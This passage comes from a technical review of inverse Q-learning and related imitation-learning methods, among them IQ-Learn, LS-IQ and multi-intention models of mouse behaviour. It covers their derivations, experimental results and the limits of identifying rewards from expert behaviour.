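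With less data, a maximum entropy method with a neural network for the reward outperformed the new methods. It generalised very well with 8 to 256 trajectories of eight steps each. The new methods overtook it only with more than 256 trajectories, when its error rose and became more variable. Even 512 trajectories provide only about four transitions per cell. Inverse action-value iteration treats each cell separately, so it can learn nothing about the expert's choices in a cell the expert didn't visit, while a network can use what it has learned about similar cells.

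The error measure also gives no evidence for the claim about true rewards, because it evaluates the resulting policy, and any reward that reproduces the expert's policy gets a perfect score. The least-norm rewards average zero across actions in each cell. If every action in an Objectworld cell earns that cell's reward, they cannot be correct in any cell where the true reward is not zero.

### Adding constraints to the expert's task

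Suppose a designer wants an agent that behaves like the expert but obeys a rule the expert ignored. Removing the forbidden actions from a clone's choices can lead it into trouble, because its earlier choices assume that it can take those actions later. Constrained inverse Q-learning instead learns a second set of action values:

$$Q^C(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} V^C(s')\, P(s' \mid s,a), \qquad V^C(s') = \max_{b \in S(s')} Q^C(s',b),$$

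where $S(s')$ is the set of permitted actions. These values account for the rule at every later step.

For example, suppose a new rule forbids collecting. A clone with that action removed would still usually continue, and would then have to quit and earn nothing. Under the inferred rewards from the table, the second state is now worth −1, so "continue" is worth −0.95 and "leave" is worth 0.05, and the constrained agent leaves. These values differ by 1, as they do under the true rewards, even though the inferred rewards are wrong.

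Adding the same number to every action value in a state changes the reward by potential shaping, which adds the discounted next value minus the current value of some function of the state. These changes cancel out as long as the transitions stay the same, even if some actions are forbidden. The undetermined number in each state therefore matters only when the transitions change, such as when a door is locked.

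Kalweit and colleagues tested the deep constrained version on lane changes in the SUMO traffic simulator. The road was a three-lane motorway 1,000 metres long with 30 to 90 vehicles. The agent could keep its lane or move left or right, while a separate controller handled acceleration and collision avoidance. The expert was a deep Q-learning agent trained on 500,000 samples and rewarded for driving smoothly and close to 20 metres per second. The expert did not have to keep right, but the imitator had to follow the German rule that a driver should move right when there is a gap of at least 20 seconds.

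With 50,000 expert transitions, the constrained agent drove only slightly slower than the expert and never broke the rule in testing. It still performed well with 1,000 transitions, about half an hour of driving. The unconstrained version nearly matched the expert's speed but copied the expert's habit of staying out of the right lane.

A constrained deep Q-learning agent that used the true reward, with the same numbers of samples and updates, did much worse than the imitator. Kalweit and colleagues suggest that the inferred reward speeds up learning because it already contains long-term information. The imitator also used information about which actions the expert preferred, and the other agent did not, so the result does not show that an inferred reward is generally better than the true one.

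### Experts with several intentions

A single reward is a poor description of an animal that looks for water and then goes home. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, allow the expert to switch between $K$ rewards, one for each intention. The current intention is hidden and follows a Markov chain, so the chance of switching depends only on which intention is active. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, alternates between three calculations:

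1. For every recorded step, use the actions before and after it to estimate the probability that the expert was following each intention.
2. Update the probabilities of switching between intentions.
3. Assign steps to intentions at random according to the estimated probabilities, and run inverse action-value iteration or inverse Q-learning separately for each intention.

Zhu and colleagues applied the model-based version to mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten mice were short of water, which was available at one end point, and ten were not. For the thirsty group, a model with two intentions best balanced fit and simplicity. The policy for the first, which they labelled "thirsty", led straight to the water and was dominant at the start. The policy for the second, labelled "tired", led back to the entrance and was dominant later. For the other group, they found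 an "exploring" intention in place of "thirsty".

In both groups, the method predicted held-out behaviour better than dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, whose rewards change smoothly over time. Zhu and colleagues concluded that abrupt switches may describe animals' intentions better than gradual drift. However, they ran their method from ten random starting points and kept the run that scored best on the test data, which somewhat inflates its scores.

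With a separate reward for every state and action, inverse action-value iteration reproduces whatever choice frequencies it is given, so the policy for each intention is just the frequency of each action among the steps assigned to that intention. A model that switched between such policies without any rewards would make the same predictions. The labyrinth results therefore support switching, but they are not evidence that mice plan with these rewards.

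A second experiment used the sampled version because the transition probabilities were unknown. Nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse had made at least 20 choices and was choosing correctly 75 per cent of the time, the water moved to the other spout. The state consisted of the last three choices and their outcomes. Zhu and colleagues found that two or three intentions fitted reasonably well, and chose three because they were easier to interpret.

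| Intention | Typical behaviour | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | repeat a successful choice, switch after a failure | 86% |
| Disengaged | repeat a successful choice, choose at random after a failure | 64% |
| Exploration | switch spouts whatever happened last time | 56% |

Exploration was most common just after the water moved and lasted only a few trials. It was also more likely when the mouse had been exploiting successfully, which suggests it was a deliberate response to the change and not a lapse of attention.

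A Markov chain cannot represent a mouse that gets thirstier the longer it goes without water. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the chance of switching depend on the animal's location and lets its rewards depend on recent states. The resulting model, SWIRL, includes multi-intention inverse Q-learning as a special case and predicted animal behaviour better than versions without history dependence. However, remembering just two positions in the labyrinth increases the number of states from 127 to 16,129.

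A recurrent neural network can summarise the history without enlarging the state space. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses one to estimate the current intention, and keeps inverse action-value iteration for the rewards. On 238 trajectories from the thirsty mice, the method, PRISM, had a test log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. It found intentions that Sheng and colleagues interpreted as seeking water, going home and exploring. But the network's input at each step includes the mouse's action at that step. If the test score uses the network's output directly, the estimated intention can depend on the action being predicted, which would inflate the score.

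The results were closer in a simulated grid where a hidden count of obstacles made the expert more likely to give up. The table shows value error under each of the expert's two intentions.

| Method | Reaching the goal | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Inverse action-value iteration, one intention | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The single-intention method did best on the goal but worst on giving up, because it had to describe both with one reward. Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. PRISM then divided the recordings into phases that they identified as approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. The grouping loses fine detail in the movements, and PRISM still needs a transition model. They propose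 removing both limits by replacing inverse action-value iteration with the deep sampled version.

### The same name in linear-quadratic control

Control engineers use the name "inverse Q-learning" for a different method. In a linear-quadratic problem, the state $x$ and the control $u$ are vectors, the dynamics are linear, and the controller minimises a quadratic cost, $x^\top N x + u^\top R u$, summed over time. The matrix $N$ penalises departures of the state from zero, and $R$ penalises control effort. The optimal control is a fixed linear function of the state, $u = Kx$, and the action-value function is quadratic in $x$ and $u$, so a single matrix describes it.

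Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps*, extended the method to systems with both continuous noise and sudden random shocks. Earlier versions covered systems without randomness. The learner knows the expert's gain $K_E$ but not the dynamics or the cost. It chooses its own $R$ and a small initial $N$, and then repeats three steps:

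1. Solve for the action-value matrix $\mathbf{Q}$ from the expert's trajectories, with some noise added to the expert's control so that the data contain enough variation.
2. Compute the gain $K$ that is optimal for this action-value function.
3. Replace $N$ with $N + (K_E - K)^\top Q_{uu} (K_E - K)$, where $Q_{uu}$ is the block of $\mathbf{Q}$ that multiplies the control.

For example, suppose the state is a single number that changes at the rate $u$, and the expert uses $u = -2x$. With $R = 1$ and an initial $N$ of 1, the first round gives a gain of −1.25 and raises $N$ to 1.56. Further updates move $N$ towards 4, for which −2 is the optimal gain. They slow down along the way because each correction depends on the square of the remaining error, and after 100 rounds $N$ is still about 3.85. The correction can only increase $N$, so the learner has to start with $N$ below 4.

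Du and colleagues prove that the learner's gains converge to the expert's if a suitable $N$ exists and the initial $N$ is smaller. They also state that the cost is not unique. In the example, an expert with $N = 4$ and $R = 1$ behaves identically to one with $N = 8$ and $R = 2$, and the learner's choice of $R$ determines which cost it finds. Apart from the added noise, the expert's control is deterministic, so there are no choice frequencies from which to estimate differences in action value. The learner instead relies on assuming that the cost is quadratic.

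## IQ-Learn and its successors, 2021 onward

IQ-Learn trains a single network for soft action values and derives both the policy and the reward from it, whereas deep inverse Q-learning trains four networks, one of which is already a behavioural clone. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) designed IQ-Learn to avoid the adversarial search in methods such as GAIL and ValueDICE, which train a policy against an opposing function. It imitated experts from very few demonstrations, but the rewards it infers depend on a penalty that the designer chooses.

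### Occupancy measures and adversarial imitation

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to 1. In the two-step example, an expert that continues and then collects has an occupancy of 0.1 for "continue" and 0.09 for "collect". The other 0.81 belongs to the time after the episode ends, which the formula treats as a state that the agent never leaves.

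A policy's expected discounted reward is the sum of its occupancies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, divided by $1-\gamma$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward under every reward function. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee held only if the designer's features captured what the expert cared about. Matching the whole occupancy measure removes that condition but requires matching many more quantities.

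GAIL (Ho and Ermon, 2016) does this by rewarding the policy for behaviour to which its classifier assigns a high probability of being the expert's. For a fixed policy and the best classifier, this probability is $\rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$, where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. Kang shows that a policy trained against this classifier minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions.

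GAIL alternates between updating the classifier and the policy, and each update changes the other's objective, so training can fail to converge or settle on a poor solution. It also needs new behaviour from the current policy after each update. An observer can't read the expert's reward from the classifier, because once the policy matches the expert, the best classifier outputs one half everywhere.

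ValueDICE, from 2019, rewrites a similar objective so that the learner can estimate it from recorded data. The method learns a Q-function but still trains the policy against that function, and Garg and colleagues point out that its gradient estimates are biased. Kang cites a 2022 analysis which found that differences in architecture and regularisation could account for all of such methods' improvement over a strong behavioural clone.

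### From reward and policy to Q alone

IQ-Learn starts from the same kind of two-sided problem:

$$\max_r \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r] - \psi(r) - \max_\pi \big( \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r] + H(\pi) \big) \Big\}.$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's discounted entropy and $\psi$ is a convex penalty on the reward. The inner problem finds the policy that earns the most reward plus entropy. The outer problem looks for a reward under which the expert does well compared with that policy. This is Ziebart's maximum entropy model, except that the reward can be any function of states and actions. Garg and colleagues reduce it to a problem in $Q$ alone in three steps:

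1. Write the reward as $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$, where $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$ under the policy. This is the inverse Bellman operator for soft values. For a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one $Q$, so the learner can search over $Q$ instead.
2. Simplify the learner's terms. The policy's reward plus entropy equals the average of $V^\pi(s) - \gamma V^\pi(s')$ over its occupancy measure. Along a trajectory, each state's value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except the value of the starting state, $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s_0)]$.
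3. Solve for the policy. For a fixed $Q$, the best policy is softmax choice, and $V^\pi$ becomes the log-sum-exp $V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ from the soft Bellman equation.

The remaining problem is to maximise

$$\mathcal{J}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)],$$

where $\phi(x)$ is $x$ minus the penalty on a reward of $x$. The objective is concave in $Q$ if $\phi$ never decreases, so gradient ascent on a table of action values cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum. A neural network loses this property, because the objective is not concave in the network's weights.

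The penalty determines which distance the method uses between the two occupancy measures. A cap on the reward gives the total variation distance, and a limit on how sharply the reward can change gives the Wasserstein distance. Garg and colleagues mostly used a squared penalty, with $\phi(x) = x - x^2/(4\alpha)$, which gives the chi-squared divergence. This $\phi$ decreases once $x$ exceeds $2\alpha$, but they show that the solution lies where $\phi$ is still increasing.

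At the solution, the reward for an action is

$$r(s,a) = 2\alpha\left(1 - \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}\right).$$

The reward is positive for state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner and negative for those it visits less often. If their visit frequencies matched exactly, every reward would be zero, and nothing would lead the softmax agent to behave like the expert. The learned policy therefore usually differs slightly from the expert's, and comes closer to it as $\alpha$ grows and the penalty weakens.

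Suppose the expert in the two-step example is the softmax agent with the true rewards. This agent continues 71 per cent of the time and collects 88 per cent of the time. The table shows what IQ-Learn would infer with unlimited data.

| | True | $\alpha = 1$ | Very weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for leave | 1 | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Reward for continue | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Reward for collect | 2 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
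| Reward for quit | 0 | −1.15 | −1.63 |
| Value lost by leaving | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Value lost by quitting | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Probability of continuing | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Probability of collecting | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

With a very weak penalty, the policy and both differences in action value are correct, but the rewards are not. If the second state became inaccessible, a softmax agent with these rewards would leave 39 per cent of the time, instead of the correct 73 per cent.

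### Changing an existing agent

A programmer can turn a soft deep Q-network into IQ-Learn by replacing its loss, which takes about 15 lines of code. The soft Q-learning loss compares $Q(s,a)$ with an observed reward plus $\gamma V(s')$. IQ-Learn has no observed reward, and with the squared penalty it minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[x - \frac{x^2}{4\alpha}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{replay}}\big[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad x = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s').$$

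The second term replaces the value of the starting state. By the cancellation in step 2, its average is the same under any policy's occupancy measure, so the learner can estimate it from any transitions it has. Garg and colleagues found that training on starting states alone made the network overfit their values. For online training, they drew half of each batch from the expert and half from the learner's own experience. For offline training, they used only the expert's transitions.

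With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp becomes an integral that is hard to compute, so IQ-Learn adds a policy network and alternates between two updates. The first changes $Q$ to increase the objective for the current policy. The second is the standard update from soft actor-critic, a forward algorithm, and always moves the policy towards the softmax of $Q$. ValueDICE also has two networks, but its policy follows the gradient of the adversarial objective, which can lead away from the softmax policy.

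### Results with few demonstrations

Garg and colleagues tested the online version on five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with one demonstration for each. The table shows average total reward.

| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
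| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

The difference was largest on Humanoid, which has the most joints to control. Even with ten demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored 5,288 there, compared with 2,057 for behavioural cloning and 2,001 for ValueDICE.

On Atari, the experts were trained deep Q-networks, and each supplied 20 demonstrations. IQ-Learn scored 19 against the expert's 21 in Pong, 320 against 376 in Breakout and 807 against 823 in Space Invaders. It did less well in BeamRider, scoring 3,025 against 4,295, but beat the expert in Q\*bert. On a scale from random play to the expert's level, it scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods such as SQIL. It needed about 300,000 steps, while GAIL and ValueDICE still played almost randomly after a million.

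The offline version of IQ-Learn also worked on small control problems. Trained on one demonstration with only every twentieth step kept, it matched the expert on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and nearly did so on CartPole. It clearly beat AVRIL, ValueDICE and behavioural cloning.

To test the inferred rewards, Garg and colleagues compared them with the simulator's own. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, compared with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. IQ-Learn's correlation was 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on Pong. The Hopper figure is for total reward over an episode. Because the robot earns reward for every step it stays upright, even a constant positive reward would correlate strongly with the true total, so the test doesn't show that IQ-Learn assigns the right reward to each action.

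### Behavioural cloning with a penalty

Without the penalty, the objective is the expert's average implied reward minus the value of the starting state. Kang shows that this is the objective of behavioural cloning. The average of $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ over the expert's occupancy measure also equals $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$, so substituting it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big].$$

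The next state's value no longer appears. For a softmax policy, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the log-probability of action $a$, so what remains is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. Only the penalty still uses the transitions. The full offline loss has the same form as the regularised cloning loss from which Reddy and colleagues derived SQIL, when that loss is computed from demonstrations alone.

Adding any function of the state to $Q$ leaves the log-likelihood unchanged, because it changes $Q$ and $V$ by the same amount. Classifier scores and inverse action-value iteration have the same ambiguity.

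Garg and colleagues nevertheless prove that the regularised problem has a unique solution. Their proof starts from a theorem that requires the penalty to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some quadratic in every direction. The penalty therefore selects one $Q$ from the many that explain the behaviour equally well, and the squared penalty favours small rewards on the expert's transitions. Kang calls this a preference rather than an identification of the true reward. Identification would need a further assumption, such as an anchor action.

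Even with the squared penalty, a unique solution is not guaranteed, because the penalty applies only to actions the expert takes. It is strongly convex only if the expert takes every action in every state. If the expert in the two-step example always continues and collects, lowering the rewards for leaving and quitting always improves the objective a little and incurs no penalty, so there is no best solution. The rewards for continuing and collecting approach zero while the other two fall without limit. RCAL's scores for the same record followed much the same pattern, but its margin let them stop at −1.

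The penalty can still help imitation, because it links each state's values to those of the next. When Garg and colleagues removed this link on CartPole by setting the discount factor to zero, offline training from one demonstration became unstable. Fitting the expert's actions more closely might not help imitation in the same way. In one experiment from *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025), cloning performed poorly even though it gave the recorded actions a probability of almost 1.

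An online learner also sees what happens in states outside the demonstrations. Garg and colleagues built a 100-step problem in which the expert's first action leads half the time to a state missing from the demonstration they used. Cloning earned 54 on average because it had no example of what to do there. Online IQ-Learn and SQIL both earned the maximum of 100.

### LS-IQ: bounded rewards and terminal states

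IQ-Learn's rewards can become extremely negative. If the learner takes an action 100 times as often as the expert does, the formula $2\alpha(1 - \rho_\pi/\rho_E)$ gives it a reward of $-198\alpha$. In their continuous-control experiments, Garg and colleagues applied the penalty to the learner's states as well as the expert's to make training more stable. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) analyses that change and bases its method on it.

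With a squared penalty of strength $c$ on an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's behaviour, the best reward for a fixed policy is

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

This reward always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. The action that the learner takes 100 times as often as the expert now gets a reward of about $-0.98/c$. Actions that the expert never takes also have a finite reward once the learner has tried them.

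Completing the square in the objective gives a second interpretation. Apart from the entropy term, maximising it is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[\big(r_Q(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{c}\big)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\Big[\big(r_Q(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{c}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $r_Q$ is the reward that $Q$ implies. This is a squared Bellman error with a reward of $1/c$ for the expert's transitions and $-1/c$ for the learner's. SQIL uses the same kind of loss with rewards of 1 and 0, so LS-IQ connects it to a divergence between occupancy measures. The bound on rewards also limits how large the action values can be, and LS-IQ clips them to that range during training.

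Al-Hafez and colleagues also corrected the treatment of absorbing states, which the agent never leaves, such as the state after a crash or a completed task. Many implementations set the value after an episode ends to zero, which removes the incentive to finish a task. If the expert finishes and the learner wanders around, the expert spends much more time in the finished state. With $c = 1$, that state should therefore have a reward close to 1 at every step, which is worth almost 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. LS-IQ gives the finished state a value based on its implied reward, and it outperformed earlier methods most clearly in environments with absorbing states. *RAPID* (2025) later used LS-IQ to train a planner for fast drone flight from camera images.

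A later theoretical paper, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports using both penalties. It combines a squared reward penalty on both occupancy measures with a penalty on how far the policy moves from a reference policy. With $N$ demonstrations and $K$ episodes of practice, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/N + 1/K$, apart from logarithmic factors. General error bounds for earlier adversarial methods shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{K}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as much data instead of 10. The faster rate applies to the regularised objective with fixed penalties, and does not guarantee that the policy approaches the expert's performance under the true reward equally fast.

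### Imperfect, undesirable and stopped demonstrations

IQ-Learn treats every demonstration as something to copy. In many applications a few experts supply a little data and less skilled people supply much more. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *SPRINQL*, assume that someone has sorted the demonstrations into levels of expertise. Their offline method makes three changes to IQ-Learn:

- The learner matches a weighted mixture of the occupancy measures at all levels, with the largest weight on the experts.
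- A reference reward $\bar r$, learned from the ranking, gives higher totals to trajectories from higher levels. The penalty becomes $(r - \bar r)^2$, so the method prefers rewards close to the reference instead of close to zero.
- An extra term keeps action values low where the data provide little support, because offline methods tend to overestimate them.

IQ-Learn's derivation no longer holds with the new penalty, because softmax choice may not solve the inner problem. Hoang and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound on the objective. When action values are non-negative, this bound is concave in $Q$ and softmax choice is again the best policy.

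The weaker demonstrations came from adding noise to an expert's actions. The MuJoCo tasks used 1,000 expert transitions, 10,000 from a middle level and 25,000 from the lowest. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert about 100. The average also includes two other robot-arm tasks.

| Method | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Arm pushing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRINQL | 73.6 | 77.0 | 82.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 |
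| Cloning, weighted by level | 12.9 | 47.3 | 19.6 | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Cloning, expert data only | −3.2 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| IQ-Learn, expert data only | −3.4 | −3.4 | 2.4 | 26.3 | 6.7 |
| IQ-Learn, all data | −6.1 | −58.2 | 0.8 | 8.3 | −8.6 |

Online, IQ-Learn had nearly matched its expert on Humanoid from one full demonstration, which is about a thousand transitions. Offline, with a thousand transitions, it did barely better than a random policy and about as badly as cloning. The experiments used different experts and implementations, but the contrast suggests that practice in the simulator was essential to the original MuJoCo results.

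SPRINQL's performance fell when Hoang and colleagues removed either occupancy-measure matching or the reference reward. Its inferred rewards correlated well with the true ones. But the ranking provides information that ordinary demonstrations lack, and the method still needs a large amount of weaker data with reliable labels.

UNIQ (2024), by the same three researchers, learns from demonstrations of behaviour to avoid. It maximises the distance between the learner's occupancy measure and that of the undesirable behaviour, and uses unlabelled demonstrations to make training practical.

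DO-IQS (2025) applies inverse Q-learning to optimal stopping, where the only decision is whether to continue or stop, such as whether to keep a machine running or shut it down. Each record contains at most one stop, so there is little data near the boundary between the two choices. The method also predicts what happens next, so that its action values account for how the process changes over time.

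### Recovering the reward separately

Garg and colleagues noted that the rewards IQ-Learn infers depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse in other environments, and suggested training a separate reward model from the learned action values. BiCQL-ML (2025) separates the reward from the action values by giving it its own parameters. This brings back a loop that IQ-Learn had removed, in which the method alternates between learning conservative action values for the current reward and changing the reward so that the expert's actions score higher.

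*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* avoids the loop by learning the action values first. It starts with a diffusion policy, a behavioural clone that generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Training such a policy also yields its score, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the action. If the expert makes softmax choices, this is the gradient of its soft action values:

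$$\nabla_a \log \pi_E(a \mid s) = \nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose a driver's steering angle is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one degree. The score at angle $a$ is $-a$, so the action value is $-a^2/2$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on the angle. The method recovers how much value each steering error loses, but not the constant, which can differ from state to state.

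The method therefore has three stages:

1. Train a Q-network whose gradient matches the score, with a small margin between the expert's action and nearby alternatives. Then fit the soft state values.
2. Learn an offset for each state by making the implied rewards small and setting the values of absorbing states to zero.
3. Train a reward network to predict the implied rewards.

The second stage uses a squared penalty similar to IQ-Learn's, so it also favours small rewards among the possible ones. Setting the value of absorbing states to zero adds some information about the level, as long as the true reward there is zero. Removing the offset made the recovered rewards worse on every kind of task in the experiments.

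The tasks were three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand that turns a pen, and pushing a T-shaped block into place. On the same states and actions, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for the next-best method and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn looks much weaker in these comparisons than in the episode totals on Hopper, which are a less demanding test. On the smallest maze, training took 0.43 hours, compared with 6.88 for IQ-Learn. Performance fell with fewer demonstrations, because the gradients are reliable only near actions that the expert has taken.

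### A comparison on chip placement

In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested IQ-Learn's rewards on the industrial problem of arranging large blocks, such as memories, on a chip. Reinforcement learning methods usually reward short wires, but experts also consider congestion, timing and other qualities that are hard to put into a formula. Finished layouts don't record the order of the experts' decisions, so the researchers assumed an order and turned each layout into a sequence of placements.

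Two methods learned a reward from these sequences of expert block placements. The first was IQ-Learn. Placing a block always has the same result, so $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ gives the implied reward without averaging over next states. The second compared each expert placement with a random legal one and trained the reward to be higher for the expert's. Each method learned from 50 layouts of a single design, separately for two sets of designs. The table shows how often the expert's placement had the highest reward among several candidates.

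| Design | Random reward | Wire length | IQ-Learn | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133, used in training | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| superblue1, used in training | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ariane136, new but similar | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| superblue18, new and different | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The preference method was nearly perfect on familiar designs but no better than chance on the very different one. This measure also favours the preference method, which trains the immediate reward to rank the expert's action first, whereas IQ-Learn trains the action values to do so. A correct reward need not be highest for the expert's action. In the two-step example, the true reward is higher for leaving than for continuing, so the true reward would score only 50 per cent.

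Layouts are therefore a better test than the accuracy scores. On seven new designs, Chen and colleagues compared both methods with two other reinforcement learning systems and a conventional placement program. IQ-Learn's reward led to the best average rank on five of six measures, including wire length and congestion, and the third best on the sixth, worst timing delay. Its wires were 5.4 per cent shorter than those from the preference-based reward, and congestion was more than 70 per cent lower. Although the designs were new, placing a block changed the layout in the same way on every chip, so the test did not involve the change in dynamics that Garg and colleagues had warned about.

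## What behaviour can and cannot determine: identification results up to 2026

IQ-Learn's penalty selects one of the many rewards that explain an expert's choices, and a different penalty would select another. Which reward is selected hardly matters for imitation, but it does matter for predicting what people would do after a change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past sales provide almost no evidence of how buyers would respond to a cut. Economists instead inferred buyers' preferences from their choices and simulated other tax rates. Predictions like these depend on having the right reward, so researchers in economics and machine learning have worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with a given pattern of behaviour.

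### What choices reveal about Q

Suppose an observer has unlimited data and knows the transition probabilities. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, the observer learns only that no other action there has a higher value. If the expert makes softmax choices, the observer can use the Hotz–Miller inversion to turn choice probabilities into differences between action values, measured in units of the noise scale $\sigma$. The observer still doesn't know the level of Q in each state or the size of $\sigma$, and needs outside information to convert $\sigma$ into money. In the two-step example, the log-odds of collecting over quitting are 2, so if the observer knows that collecting pays £2 more than quitting, $\sigma$ must be £1.

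### Potential shaping and the log-policy reward

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can add a certain kind of bonus to a reward without changing which policies are optimal. The bonus is the discounted next value minus the current value of any function of the state, $\Phi$, called the potential. Kang proves the same for soft values. With $\sigma = 1$, let the shaped reward be

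$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Its soft action values are $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. To check this, note that subtracting $\Phi(s')$ from every action value in $s'$ lowers the log-sum-exp there by exactly $\Phi(s')$. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for $\tilde r$ is therefore

$$\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big(V(s') - \Phi(s')\big) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \Phi(s) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

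This is the equation's only solution. All the action values in a state have moved by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

Choosing $\Phi = V$ makes the shaped reward $Q(s,a) - V(s) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the logarithm of the expert's policy is itself a reward that explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use it as a pseudo-reward. Under this reward every state has a soft value of $\log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0$, so the agent gains nothing by looking ahead. The immediate reward already includes all the future value that the expert cared about. A behavioural clone estimates these log-probabilities, so every clone provides a reward of this kind.

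No other rewards fit. If a reward explains the policy, its action values must equal $\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$, and the inverse Bellman operator then gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that $V$ here can be any function of the state, and that each choice of $V$ corresponds to exactly one reward. Behaviour therefore leaves $n$ numbers undetermined in a problem with $n$ states. In the two-step example, which has four rewards and two observed choice probabilities, the undetermined numbers are the values of the two states. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established the equivalent result for economic models in 2002.

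The log-policy reward also contains no discount factor, so it explains the same behaviour for any $\gamma$. If rewards can take any form, we cannot tell how far ahead the expert plans from choices in a single environment. Rust could test whether Zurcher planned ahead only because he had restricted how maintenance costs depend on mileage.

### Anchor actions

Magnac and Thesmar restored a unique answer by assuming that the observer knows the reward of one action in every state, the anchor action $a_s$. In a study of shoppers, for example, it might be buying nothing, with a reward of zero. The soft value of a state equals the action value of any action minus the log-probability of that action. Applied to the anchor, this gives

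$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

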